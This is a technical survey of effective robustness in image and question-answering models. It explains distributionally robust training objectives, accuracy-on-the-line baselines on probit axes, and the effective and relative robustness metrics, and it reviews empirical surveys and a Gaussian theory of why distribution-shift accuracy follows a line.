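# Effective robustness: do distributionally robust training objectives beat the accuracy-on-the-line trend?

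## What effective robustness measures

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A tumour classifier trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may receive slides from another hospital, which stains them differently. A model trained to identify animals in photographs from one set of forest cameras may have to work with cameras in new places. Accuracy usually falls under such shifts, and researchers have proposed many training methods to limit the fall. Effective robustness is a measure for judging those methods. It compares a model's accuracy on the shifted data with that of ordinarily trained models that do equally well on familiar data.

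The comparison matters because a method can raise accuracy on shifted data in two ways. It may help the model cope with the shift, or it may make the model more accurate on all data, which doesn't count as a gain in robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed effective robustness to separate these cases in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They observed that papers on robust training typically base their claims on a higher score on some shifted test set, and that in many cases the model's higher score on the ordinary test set already explained the gain.

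Their illustration compares two models. The first scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model's shifted accuracy is one percentage point higher, but its accuracy dropped 14 points under the shift while the first model's dropped 5, so it would be odd to call the second more robust.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same distribution as the task's training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test examples from a different distribution. When a model has also learned from a large outside dataset, it is no longer clear which examples count as OOD. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) still uses "ID" for the task's own training distribution in this case.

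Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case:

minimize over θ: sup over Q in A of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and E_Q the expected value when examples are drawn from the distribution Q. The ambiguity set A is a collection of distributions that the designer chooses in advance. "Sup" is the supremum, in effect the largest expected loss across the distributions in A. DRO looks for the model that makes this largest expected loss as small as possible.

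Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is much older than deep learning. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. The paper also connects DRO with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mixture they don't know, even though the unknown urn may offer equal or better odds. Maxmin expected utility, an economic theory that is one of DRO's foundations, extends classical expected utility to account for this preference.

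DRO depends on the choice of ambiguity set, which is often all distributions within a tunable radius of the training data. At radius zero, only the training data remain and DRO becomes ERM. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses two versions, both easiest to understand as rules for reweighting training examples.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss on the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. With 1,000 training examples, ERM gives each one a weight of 1/1,000. Under CVaR at α = 0.1, the opponent can raise any weight to 1/100, so it puts all the weight on the 100 examples with the highest loss. At α = 1, no weight can exceed 1/1,000, so CVaR is the same as ERM.

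Chi-squared DRO limits how far the weights as a whole can move from equal. For weights q₁ to q_N that add up to one, the chi-squared divergence is the sum of (N·qᵢ − 1)² over all examples, divided by 2N. It is 0 for equal weights and 4.5 for the CVaR weighting just described. Training minimizes the largest weighted loss over all weights whose divergence is within a chosen radius. A softer variant drops the limit and instead subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence from the weighted loss when choosing the worst-case weights.

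Group DRO needs group labels for the training examples, and it minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it, for example, on photographs of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, which makes four groups. Formally, the objective is the worst case over all mixtures of the groups, but expected loss is linear in the mixing proportions, so no mixture has a higher loss than the worst single group. Sagawa and colleagues preferred groups to a wide ball of distributions around the training data because such a ball can include implausible distributions, and training against those makes a model too pessimistic.

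In all of these forms, the opponent can only change how much each training example or group counts, so with a finite training set, no weight goes to an image outside it. Other ambiguity sets can include examples that differ from the recorded ones. One is a Wasserstein ball, which measures distance by how far probability must be moved from place to place. Kuhn and colleagues also relate DRO to adversarial training, which alters training inputs to mislead the model and then trains it to give the right answers. "Robust objective" is a convenient name for the whole family.

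DRO is also harder to run than ERM. Small random batches give an unbiased estimate of the gradient in ERM, but the supremum in DRO's objective makes the estimate biased. Levy and colleagues attributed the slow uptake of DRO in machine learning to a lack of scalable methods. Their own algorithms needed between 9 and 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the full training set at each step. Even so, their ImageNet experiment trained linear models, and to their knowledge it was the largest DRO problem solved by 2020.

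A DRO objective controls the expected loss on the distributions in its ambiguity set. Nobody can tell from the objective whether a newly collected set of photographs comes from one of those distributions. Showing that DRO helps on real shifts therefore requires tests against a baseline.

### The trend line as a baseline

The baseline comes from a pattern in the accuracies of ordinary models. ImageNet is a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to rebuild its test set by the same procedure. Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against ImageNetV2 accuracy for dozens of models with no special robustness features, and the points lay almost exactly on a line. Every model did worse on ImageNetV2, by an amount predictable from its ImageNet score.

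The line is straight only when the axes are rescaled. Accuracy is bounded between 0 and 100%, which limits the room for a linear relation, and a gain from 50% to 51% is a much smaller achievement than a gain from 98% to 99%. The probit scale addresses both problems by replacing an accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 97.7% becomes 2, so a gain from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as a gain from 50% to 84%. The logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), has nearly the same effect.

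How much does the stretching matter? Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, compared the options on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They report R², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for:

| Axes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain percentages | 0.981 | 0.984 |
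| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

A linear fit to plain percentage accuracies already works well, and the choice between probit and logit scaling hardly matters. Transforming the accuracies helps mainly when a plot includes both very weak and very strong models.

On probit axes the baseline function is

β(x) = Φ(slope × Φ⁻¹(x) + offset)

The baseline function takes an ID accuracy x and returns the OOD accuracy that a standard model with that ID accuracy would have. Taori and colleagues fit their version on logit axes, using only models with no training data beyond the standard ImageNet set and no design features aimed at robustness. The logit line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 has a slope of 0.92 and an offset of −0.49, so it maps an ID accuracy of 75% to an OOD accuracy of about 63%. This agrees with the 12-point drop that *Data Determines Distributional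 Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) gives as typical for ImageNet models. For CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt test set CIFAR-10.1, the fitted line maps 95% to about 88%.

### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness, written ρ, is the vertical distance of a model f from this baseline:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The stretched axes are used only to fit the line. The function β converts the line's prediction back into an accuracy, so ρ is a difference in ordinary percentage points. A standard model has a ρ of about zero, whether its accuracy is high or low.

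Taori and colleagues paired this with relative robustness, written τ. Let f be a model and f′ the same model after a robustness intervention, which means any change to training that aims at higher OOD accuracy. Then

τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

An invented example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the line for a ten-class task has a probit slope of 0.8 and an offset of −0.28, and ordinary training yields a model on that line with 95% ID accuracy. The probit of 0.95 is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.28 gives 1.036, and Φ(1.036) is 0.85, so the model scores 85% OOD.

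Suppose someone trains the same network with a robust objective and gets 93% ID and 84% OOD accuracy. The line predicts 81.6% OOD accuracy for a model with 93% ID accuracy, so ρ is about +2.4 points, which means the new model does better on the shifted data than an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would. But τ is −1 point because the original ERM model scores 85% on the same shifted data, so the ERM model is still the better choice for anyone who has to work with that data.

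| Model | ID | OOD | Baseline β | ρ | τ | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM model | 95.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 | – | −10.0 |
| Robustly trained model | 93.0 | 84.0 | 81.6 | +2.4 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Better ERM model | 97.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 0 | +4.0 | −8.0 |
| Useful intervention | 95.0 | 87.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 | −8.0 |
| ERM model, guessing on half its inputs | 52.5 | 47.5 | 40.9 | +6.6 | −37.5 | −5.0 |

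(All figures are in percent or percentage points. The table takes τ against the ERM model in its top row.)

A useful intervention needs both ρ and τ to be positive. The better ERM model, which might simply be a larger network, gains 4 points on the shifted data, so its τ is positive, but its ρ is zero because it has only moved up along the line. The robustly trained model lies above the line, so its ρ is positive, but the intervention lowered accuracy on both tests, which makes its τ negative. Further work might recover the lost ID accuracy while keeping the model as far above the line, but nothing in the definition of ρ makes that likely.

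ρ and τ also diverge in real measurements. ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the tests in the survey by Taori and colleagues, takes short runs of video frames that look alike to people and scores a classifier on the frame it handles worst. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 points on this test. Those built on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, had an average ρ of +4.3 points but an average τ of −8.5 points. Adversarial training made these models more consistent from frame to frame, but it reduced their overall accuracy so much that the same network without it was still more accurate on the worst frames.

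### Raising ρ by guessing

The last row of the table is the ERM model modified to guess one of the ten classes at random on a randomly chosen half of its inputs. A random guess is right one time in ten, so ID accuracy falls to half of 95% plus half of 10%, which is 52.5%. The same calculation gives an OOD accuracy of 47.5%, but the line predicts only 40.9% for a model with 52.5% ID accuracy. The modified model therefore has a ρ of about +6.6 points, nearly three times that of the robustly trained model, though it is far less accurate than the ERM model on both tests. Guessing on just one input in ten yields a ρ of about +4.8 points.

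Miller and colleagues describe this construction and explain why it works. As the share of guesses grows, the two accuracies move along a straight segment from (95, 85) to (10, 10) on percentage axes. The trend line is straight on probit axes but curved on percentage axes, and in this example the curve lies below almost all of the segment. Almost any model on the segment therefore counts as effectively robust. Miller and colleagues call the intervention peculiar because it lowers both accuracies.

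A robust objective that lowers ID accuracy may gain some ρ in much the same way as random guessing does, without anyone intending it. In the invented example, letting the ERM model guess on about 2.4% of its inputs lowers its ID accuracy from 95% to 93% and leaves it at 83.2% OOD, a ρ of +1.6. So random guessing alone would produce about 1.6 of the 2.4 points that the robustly trained model gained, and only the remaining 0.8 needs another explanation. When an intervention lowers ID accuracy, comparing it with an ERM model lowered to the same ID accuracy by random guessing is fairer than comparing it with the line alone.

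The guessing model has a relative robustness, τ, of −37.5, which shows that guessing hurts it. But τ reliably reveals this harm only when the comparison is with the right model. Suppose the better ERM model, with accuracies of 97% and 89%, guesses on 2% of its inputs. Its accuracies drop to about 95.3% and 87.4%, which gives a ρ of about +1.9. Compared with the weaker ERM model at 85%, τ is +2.4, so guessing seems to improve robustness by both measures. Compared with the same model without guessing, τ is −1.6. The definition therefore requires the baseline to be the same model without the intervention, because using whatever baseline an earlier paper reported can mislead.

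### Shift gap, OOD accuracy and the choice of baseline

Two quantities simpler than ρ are also called robustness. One is the shift gap, which is OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy. It is usually negative, and the long-term goal is to bring it to zero. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* takes the view that a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should ideally also get 75% on ImageNetV2, because human accuracy is similar on the two test sets.

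The gap is a poor score for training methods. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) points out that a classifier can close the gap while its accuracies fall, and a model that guesses on every input has no gap. The gap also shrinks for reasons unrelated to robustness. In the table, the better ERM model and the useful intervention both have a gap of −8 points, even though the ERM model only moved along the line and the intervention rose above it.

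Users of a model ultimately care about its OOD accuracy, but Andreassen and colleagues stress that a model with high effective robustness can still do poorly on the shifted data compared with other models. Conversely, training on more examples of the same kind raises OOD accuracy but leaves ρ unchanged, because it moves the model along the line. Miller and colleagues accept this as a valid way to improve performance under shift. They ask only that a method claimed to offer more than better ID accuracy should land above the ERM line, and that papers report both ID and OOD accuracy and show the scatter plot.

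Since ρ is a distance from a line, any error in the line affects ρ. The line is usually fit to models trained from scratch on the task's own data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses this baseline to judge pretrained models. The baseline needs more care when the models being compared were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore calls the ordinary version "single-ID" effective robustness, to distinguish it from versions whose baselines use several ID test sets. The models used to fit the line should also range from low to high accuracy. Otherwise, computing ρ for a weak model, such as one early in its training, requires extrapolating the line.

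Small values of ρ mean little. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, all ERM models lie within one percentage point of the curve. If that is the natural scatter, a ρ of half a point is not evidence that a model beats the trend. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. At 84% accuracy, the standard error is roughly 0.4 points on a test set of 10,000 images and 1.1 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which has 1,109. On a test set of that smaller size, the robustly trained model's ρ of +2.4 would be only about two standard errors from zero, before counting any uncertainty in its ID accuracy or in the line.

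## Surveys of trained models: the linear trend and where it fails

Researchers found the trend line while looking for adaptive overfitting, a problem that arises when people keep the designs that score well on one fixed test set. Scores can then rise without the classifiers getting better on new images. By 2019, researchers had been testing new image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for adaptive overfitting by building new test sets and running a decade's worth of models on them.

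### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as possible. The CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original dataset, and two of the researchers labelled them in place of the original student labellers. The ImageNet set has 10,000 Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals, and crowdworkers checked their labels under the original instructions.

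Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equal to about five years of progress. With 10,000 images, sampling error explains about one point of that. Adaptive overfitting cannot explain the rest, because newer models dropped less than older ones even though their designers had had more chances to tune them to the old test set. AlexNet, an early deep network, went from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the top-ranked model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

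The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line in plain percentages described each set of results:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

These lines work less well for weak models. A classifier based on Fisher vectors, which predate deep networks, scored 35.1% on the old ImageNet test and 24.1% on the new one. The percentage line predicts 18.8% on the new test, and the logit line that Andreassen and colleagues later fitted predicts 25.8%. The logit slope is below 1 and the percentage slope is above 1, yet both describe a gap between ID and OOD accuracy that narrows as good models get better. This is possible because, near the top of the scale, the same step in logits adds fewer percentage points to ID accuracy than to the lower OOD accuracy.

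### A larger testbed for ImageNet

Results from two rebuilt test sets could not show whether the pattern was specific to rebuilt test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models under 213 conditions, producing about a billion predictions. The conditions included seven natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and many synthetic shifts, such as added noise or blur. They fitted each line to only the 78 standard models.

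Some of the shifted test sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so for these the horizontal axis shows ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes alone. On the four test sets that came from a different collection process, ID accuracy was a good predictor of OOD accuracy:

| Shifted test set | Content | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | The rebuilt test set | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 shared classes | 0.95 |
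| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | Video frames, 30 broad classes | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | Video frames, 24 broad classes | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit is noisier on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and because the video test sets are small. Test-set size can't be the main reason, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust is less than half as large and has the better fit.

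On ImageNet-A, another of the seven, the trend line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and for the better models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. With a single straight baseline, an ordinary model could get a large ρ just from its position relative to the bend, so Taori and colleagues fitted two lines, one on each side of ResNet-50.

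### Thousands of models and ten shifts

Miller and colleagues then took the question beyond ImageNet. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations of these models and their training checkpoints. Besides neural networks they included older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their main results, fitted on probit axes, are these:

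| Training data | OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the test set from 2019 | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another benchmark with compatible classes | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
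| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered objects whose pose the model estimates | The same task with changed lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, animal photographs from camera traps | Photographs from new camera traps | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch | 66 and 63 |

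The last two rows come from WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications. In FMoW-WILDS, a model classifies satellite images, and its OOD score is its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. Group DRO targets this kind of worst-group accuracy, but ordinary models still fall on a line.

iWildCam-WILDS has a much weaker trend, although Miller and colleagues list it among the precise ones. For models trained from scratch, the usual baseline, the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained, so a value of ρ on iWildCam-WILDS means less than the same value on FMoW-WILDS. With a different split of the camera-trap data into training and test sets, the trend was less regular still.

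### Changes that move a model along the line

With so many models, Miller and colleagues could vary one ingredient at a time. They ran three experiments on the pair CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. In the first, they changed model size, regularization (penalties that discourage overfitting) and the optimization algorithm. In the second, they tested networks after every pass through the training data, and in the third, they trained models on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of it. In each experiment, the models stayed on the line with an R² of 0.99. A network trained on 1% of the data is much less accurate, but its OOD accuracy is still what the line predicts from its ID accuracy. The same held for CINIC-10, artificial fog, YCB-Objects and FMoW-WILDS.

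The linear trend depended little on architecture or type of method. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours and kernel machines fell on the same lines as modern networks.

Taori and colleagues ran a similar check on ImageNet. They cut the number of training images per class by factors of 2 to 32, and in a separate experiment they trained on 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested all models on the 125 classes common to all three sets. Accuracy changed in both experiments, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. All of these training sets were subsets of ImageNet, so the experiments can't rule out a benefit from larger or more varied data.

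The subsampling results also don't establish whether DRO keeps a model on the line. Random subsampling changes the number of training examples but keeps the same mix on average, while a DRO objective such as CVaR changes the mix by reweighting the examples.

### Shifts without a usable line

The linear trend fails most clearly on Camelyon17-WILDS, where models decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so random variation between runs can't explain all of it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't bring the models closer to a line. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the variation but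 did not remove it.

One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set behaves like a much smaller one. Miller and colleagues simulated this by making many altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. Near-copies in the test set increased the OOD variation far more than near-copies in the training set. This makes the explanation plausible for Camelyon17-WILDS, though the experiment used different data.

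ρ means little when the spread is this wide. Suppose a line fitted to Camelyon17-WILDS predicts 70% OOD accuracy for models with 95% ID accuracy, and a DRO-trained network with that ID accuracy scores 90% OOD. Its ρ would be +20 points, yet some ERM models with the same ID accuracy score higher. A fair test would have to compare many DRO runs with many ERM runs.

The second failure involves a simpler shift. Miller and colleagues added isotropic Gaussian noise, which disturbs every pixel independently and by the same typical amount, to CIFAR-10 test images, and R² fell to 0.44. When they instead used Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together, R² rose to 0.93. How well ID accuracy predicts accuracy on noisy images therefore depends on the covariance of the noise. A simple Gaussian model of the data had predicted this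 difference. Across image corruptions in general, the trend was closer to linear on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Miller and colleagues did not explain why.

The linear trend does not hold for adversarial examples. ERM models usually have almost no accuracy on images altered to fool them, whatever their ID accuracy, while models trained with several robust methods reach a useful level. A robust objective can therefore make a model far more accurate than ERM models when the test matches the worst case it was trained for.

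### Question answering

The trend also appears in text. SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question. The usual score, F1, measures how much the marked words overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 100. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) created four new SQuAD test sets with one procedure, changing only the source of the passages. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard.

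| Source of the passages | Slope | R² | Average model drop (F1) | Average human drop (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, new articles | 0.92 | 0.99 | Little or none | – |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.36 | 0.89 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The researchers produced the human scores themselves, answering about 1,000 questions per test set after practising on 500. Their scores fell by at most 3 points, so harder questions can explain only a small part of the models' drop on Reddit and Amazon text. The linear fits are looser on these two sources, so ρ would be less certain there.

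*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended this to over 350 models and 15 OOD datasets, with SQuAD as the ID data. Fully fine-tuned models followed one trend regardless of architecture, and size had no strong relation to effective robustness. RXF and FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods that use adversarial training, also stayed on the trend. Models not trained on SQuAD, or given only a few examples in their input, lay above it. Every model started from a pretrained language model, so a ρ of zero means that a model matches the trend for fine-tuned language models, not the trend for models trained from scratch. The plotted OOD score is an average over the 15 datasets, which can hide departures from the trend on individual ones.

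OOD performance is now well known to depend on ID performance, so *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this before comparing language models' scores on different OOD test sets. Otherwise, two OOD scores could correlate merely because both depend on ID performance.

### Checking for a line without labels

Fitting a trend line requires correct labels for the OOD data, which are often expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) partly avoids this requirement by using agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction, right or wrong. Measuring agreement requires no labels. Baek and colleagues plotted ID and OOD agreement against each other on probit axes for many pairs of neural networks. When the networks' accuracies formed a line, their agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and offset.

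| Shift | Accuracy: slope | Accuracy: R² | Agreement: slope | Agreement: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.999 | 0.857 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.999 | 0.839 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.263 | 0.381 | 0.226 |

A practitioner can therefore plot agreements first. If they scatter, as on Camelyon17-WILDS, ID accuracy is probably a poor guide to OOD accuracy. If they form a line, the practitioner can use its slope and offset to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Where the line held, these estimates were off by 2 points or less on average. The two lines match only for neural networks. Random forests and other older methods had accuracies on the common line, but their agreements followed a different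 one.

The method can check for a trend but is too coarse to replace the baseline for ρ. On ImageNetV2, at 75% ID accuracy, the accuracy line of Baek and colleagues gives 62.9% and their agreement line gives 64.9%. This 2-point error is as large as the effective robustness of many models people want to assess. Later work, such as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), adapts the method to large pretrained models. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) cautions that neither kind of line holds for every shift.

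### How widely the trend holds in recent surveys

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent collection, with 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It compares ten ways of predicting OOD performance without labels and does not report how well ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. But one of the ten is the agreement method, which should work where the trend holds. The paper scores it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly and −1 if it reverses their order.

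The agreement method scored above 0.7, the threshold Yu and colleagues set for an effective method, on 20 of the 29 datasets. It reached 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.979 on microscope images of cells from new experimental batches, and about 0.81 on two text datasets. The nine datasets below the threshold include both camera-trap datasets (0.508 and 0.422), ImageNet-A (0.197) and Camelyon17-WILDS (−0.637). They also include all three datasets that use the worst-off group as the OOD test: Waterbirds (0.473), CelebA (0.162) and CheXpert (−0.530). The trend seems least dependable on the kind of problem group DRO is meant to solve.

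However, rank correlation is an imperfect measure of the linear trend. On CIFAR-10.1 the agreement method scores only 0.850, although Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect line there. A likely reason is that Yu and colleagues used 57 well-trained networks, whose accuracies probably lie close together, while Miller and colleagues used over a thousand models that varied widely in quality. Small errors change the order of similar models but hardly affect a line that runs from very weak models to very strong ones. Even when R² is high, the line may therefore be a poor predictor of differences among the best models.

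Two smaller studies reach different results. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under nuisance changes whose strength can vary continuously, and finds that ID and OOD accuracy again correlate. Larger models lost less accuracy, but in one family of networks this advantage disappeared after the researchers controlled for ID accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) tests shifts in how labels are distributed across the sources of a dataset, and finds no strong correlation between ID and OOD worst-group accuracy. However, it used five random seeds, which is too few to establish that no trend exists.

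### From surveyed models to training methods

Miller and colleagues define a pair of distributions as having the correlation property for a family of models if every model's OOD accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of what the line predicts. They conjecture a one-point tolerance on shifts like ImageNet to ImageNetV2, but the conjecture covers only ERM models.

A survey can make such a conjecture credible for the kinds of models it contains. If a thousand ERM models fall near the line, the next one very probably will too. But surveys contain the models that people happened to train, mostly with similar methods and for high ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues had no DRO models in their testbed because they knew of none pretrained on ImageNet. Adding more ERM models would not have shown whether DRO models follow the same line.

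Yu and colleagues also trained models with four methods designed for better OOD performance, and the agreement method ranked the models from each about as well as it ranked ERM models. But they computed these correlations separately for each method, and a method's correlation would be the same even if all its models lay 5 points above the ERM line. Revealing a gain in effective robustness would require plotting all the models together against a common baseline.

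Miller and colleagues knew of no model trained only on ID data, apart from random guessing, that departed substantially from the line on the shifts in their conjecture. They thought it plausible that the correlation property holds for all "useful" models of this kind, but had no satisfactory definition of "useful". One reproducible counterexample would refute this stronger conjecture, but if the conjecture is true, no DRO objective can produce a useful model well above the line on those shifts without outside data.

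## Theory: why models fall on a line and what could lift one off it

Miller and colleagues' conjecture is based on observation, and no general theory explains why it should hold. But a few simplified models of distribution shift do produce a line, and we can use them to work out what a training method would need to beat it.

### Why classical bounds do not predict a line

The older theory of learning under distribution shift limits how much a model's accuracy can change. For a training distribution D and a shifted distribution D′, a typical result has the form

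|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the two distributions. One choice is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same event. Refined versions use a divergence tailored to the classifiers under study, but they still only limit the size of the change.

The bound predicts little about accuracy on ImageNetV2. Some ImageNet models lost 14 points on it, so d must be at least 0.14. For a model with 75% ID accuracy, the bound then allows any OOD accuracy from 61% to 89%, while ordinary models with that ID accuracy all score about 63%. The bound is precise only when d is close to zero, which makes the two accuracies almost equal, so it cannot explain a drop that is both large and predictable. Newer theory often has the same form. *Into the danger zone* (2026), which studies extrapolation in scientific machine learning,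 reports that existing theory bounds the test error by adding penalties for the discrepancy between training and test distributions.

### A Gaussian model that produces a line

Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers, the class centre yμ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

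The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity is Gaussian with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

acc_D(θ) = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖))

and the fraction in brackets is the probit of the ID accuracy. The shift then changes both the class centres and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the original signal, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a random direction of length one along which the centre moves by β. Putting the new values into the accuracy formula gives

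Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

Without the last term, this is a straight line on probit axes with slope α/γ. The last term depends on θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, the alignment of the classifier with Δ, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If θ is independent of Δ, the two are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, and their alignment is typically about 1/√d. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the line in probits is at most

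(β/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

If α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the line's prediction for a classifier with 95% ID accuracy is 87.5% OOD accuracy. The probit of 95% is 1.645, and multiplying it by 0.7 gives 1.15, the probit of 87.5%. By the theorem, when d = 100,000, the classifier's OOD accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of that prediction with 95% probability. With the same probability, 1,000 classifiers are all within about 0.3 points of the line.

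Miller and colleagues simulated this setting with small training sets. Logistic and ridge regression followed the predicted line, and nonlinear methods such as nearest neighbours did too, although the theorem does not cover them.

The model was intended as a starting point and differs from real data in obvious ways. For example, its line passes through 50% on both axes, while the line fitted for ImageNetV2 has an offset. The model is useful because it isolates the alignment with Δ as one thing a method has to change to leave the line.

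### Information about the shift

Theorem 1 makes no assumption about the training loss. Miller and colleagues point out that it applies to any procedure that trains a linear classifier on samples from D, because the resulting classifier is independent of Δ.

DRO methods that reweight the training examples, minimize the loss of the worst-off group or train on perturbed inputs all compute θ from the same samples as ERM. One can therefore infer from the theorem that a DRO solution may differ from the ERM solution in ID accuracy but will lie on the same line. A DRO solution could leave the line if its ambiguity set carries information about Δ, for instance because its designer knows how the deployment data will differ.

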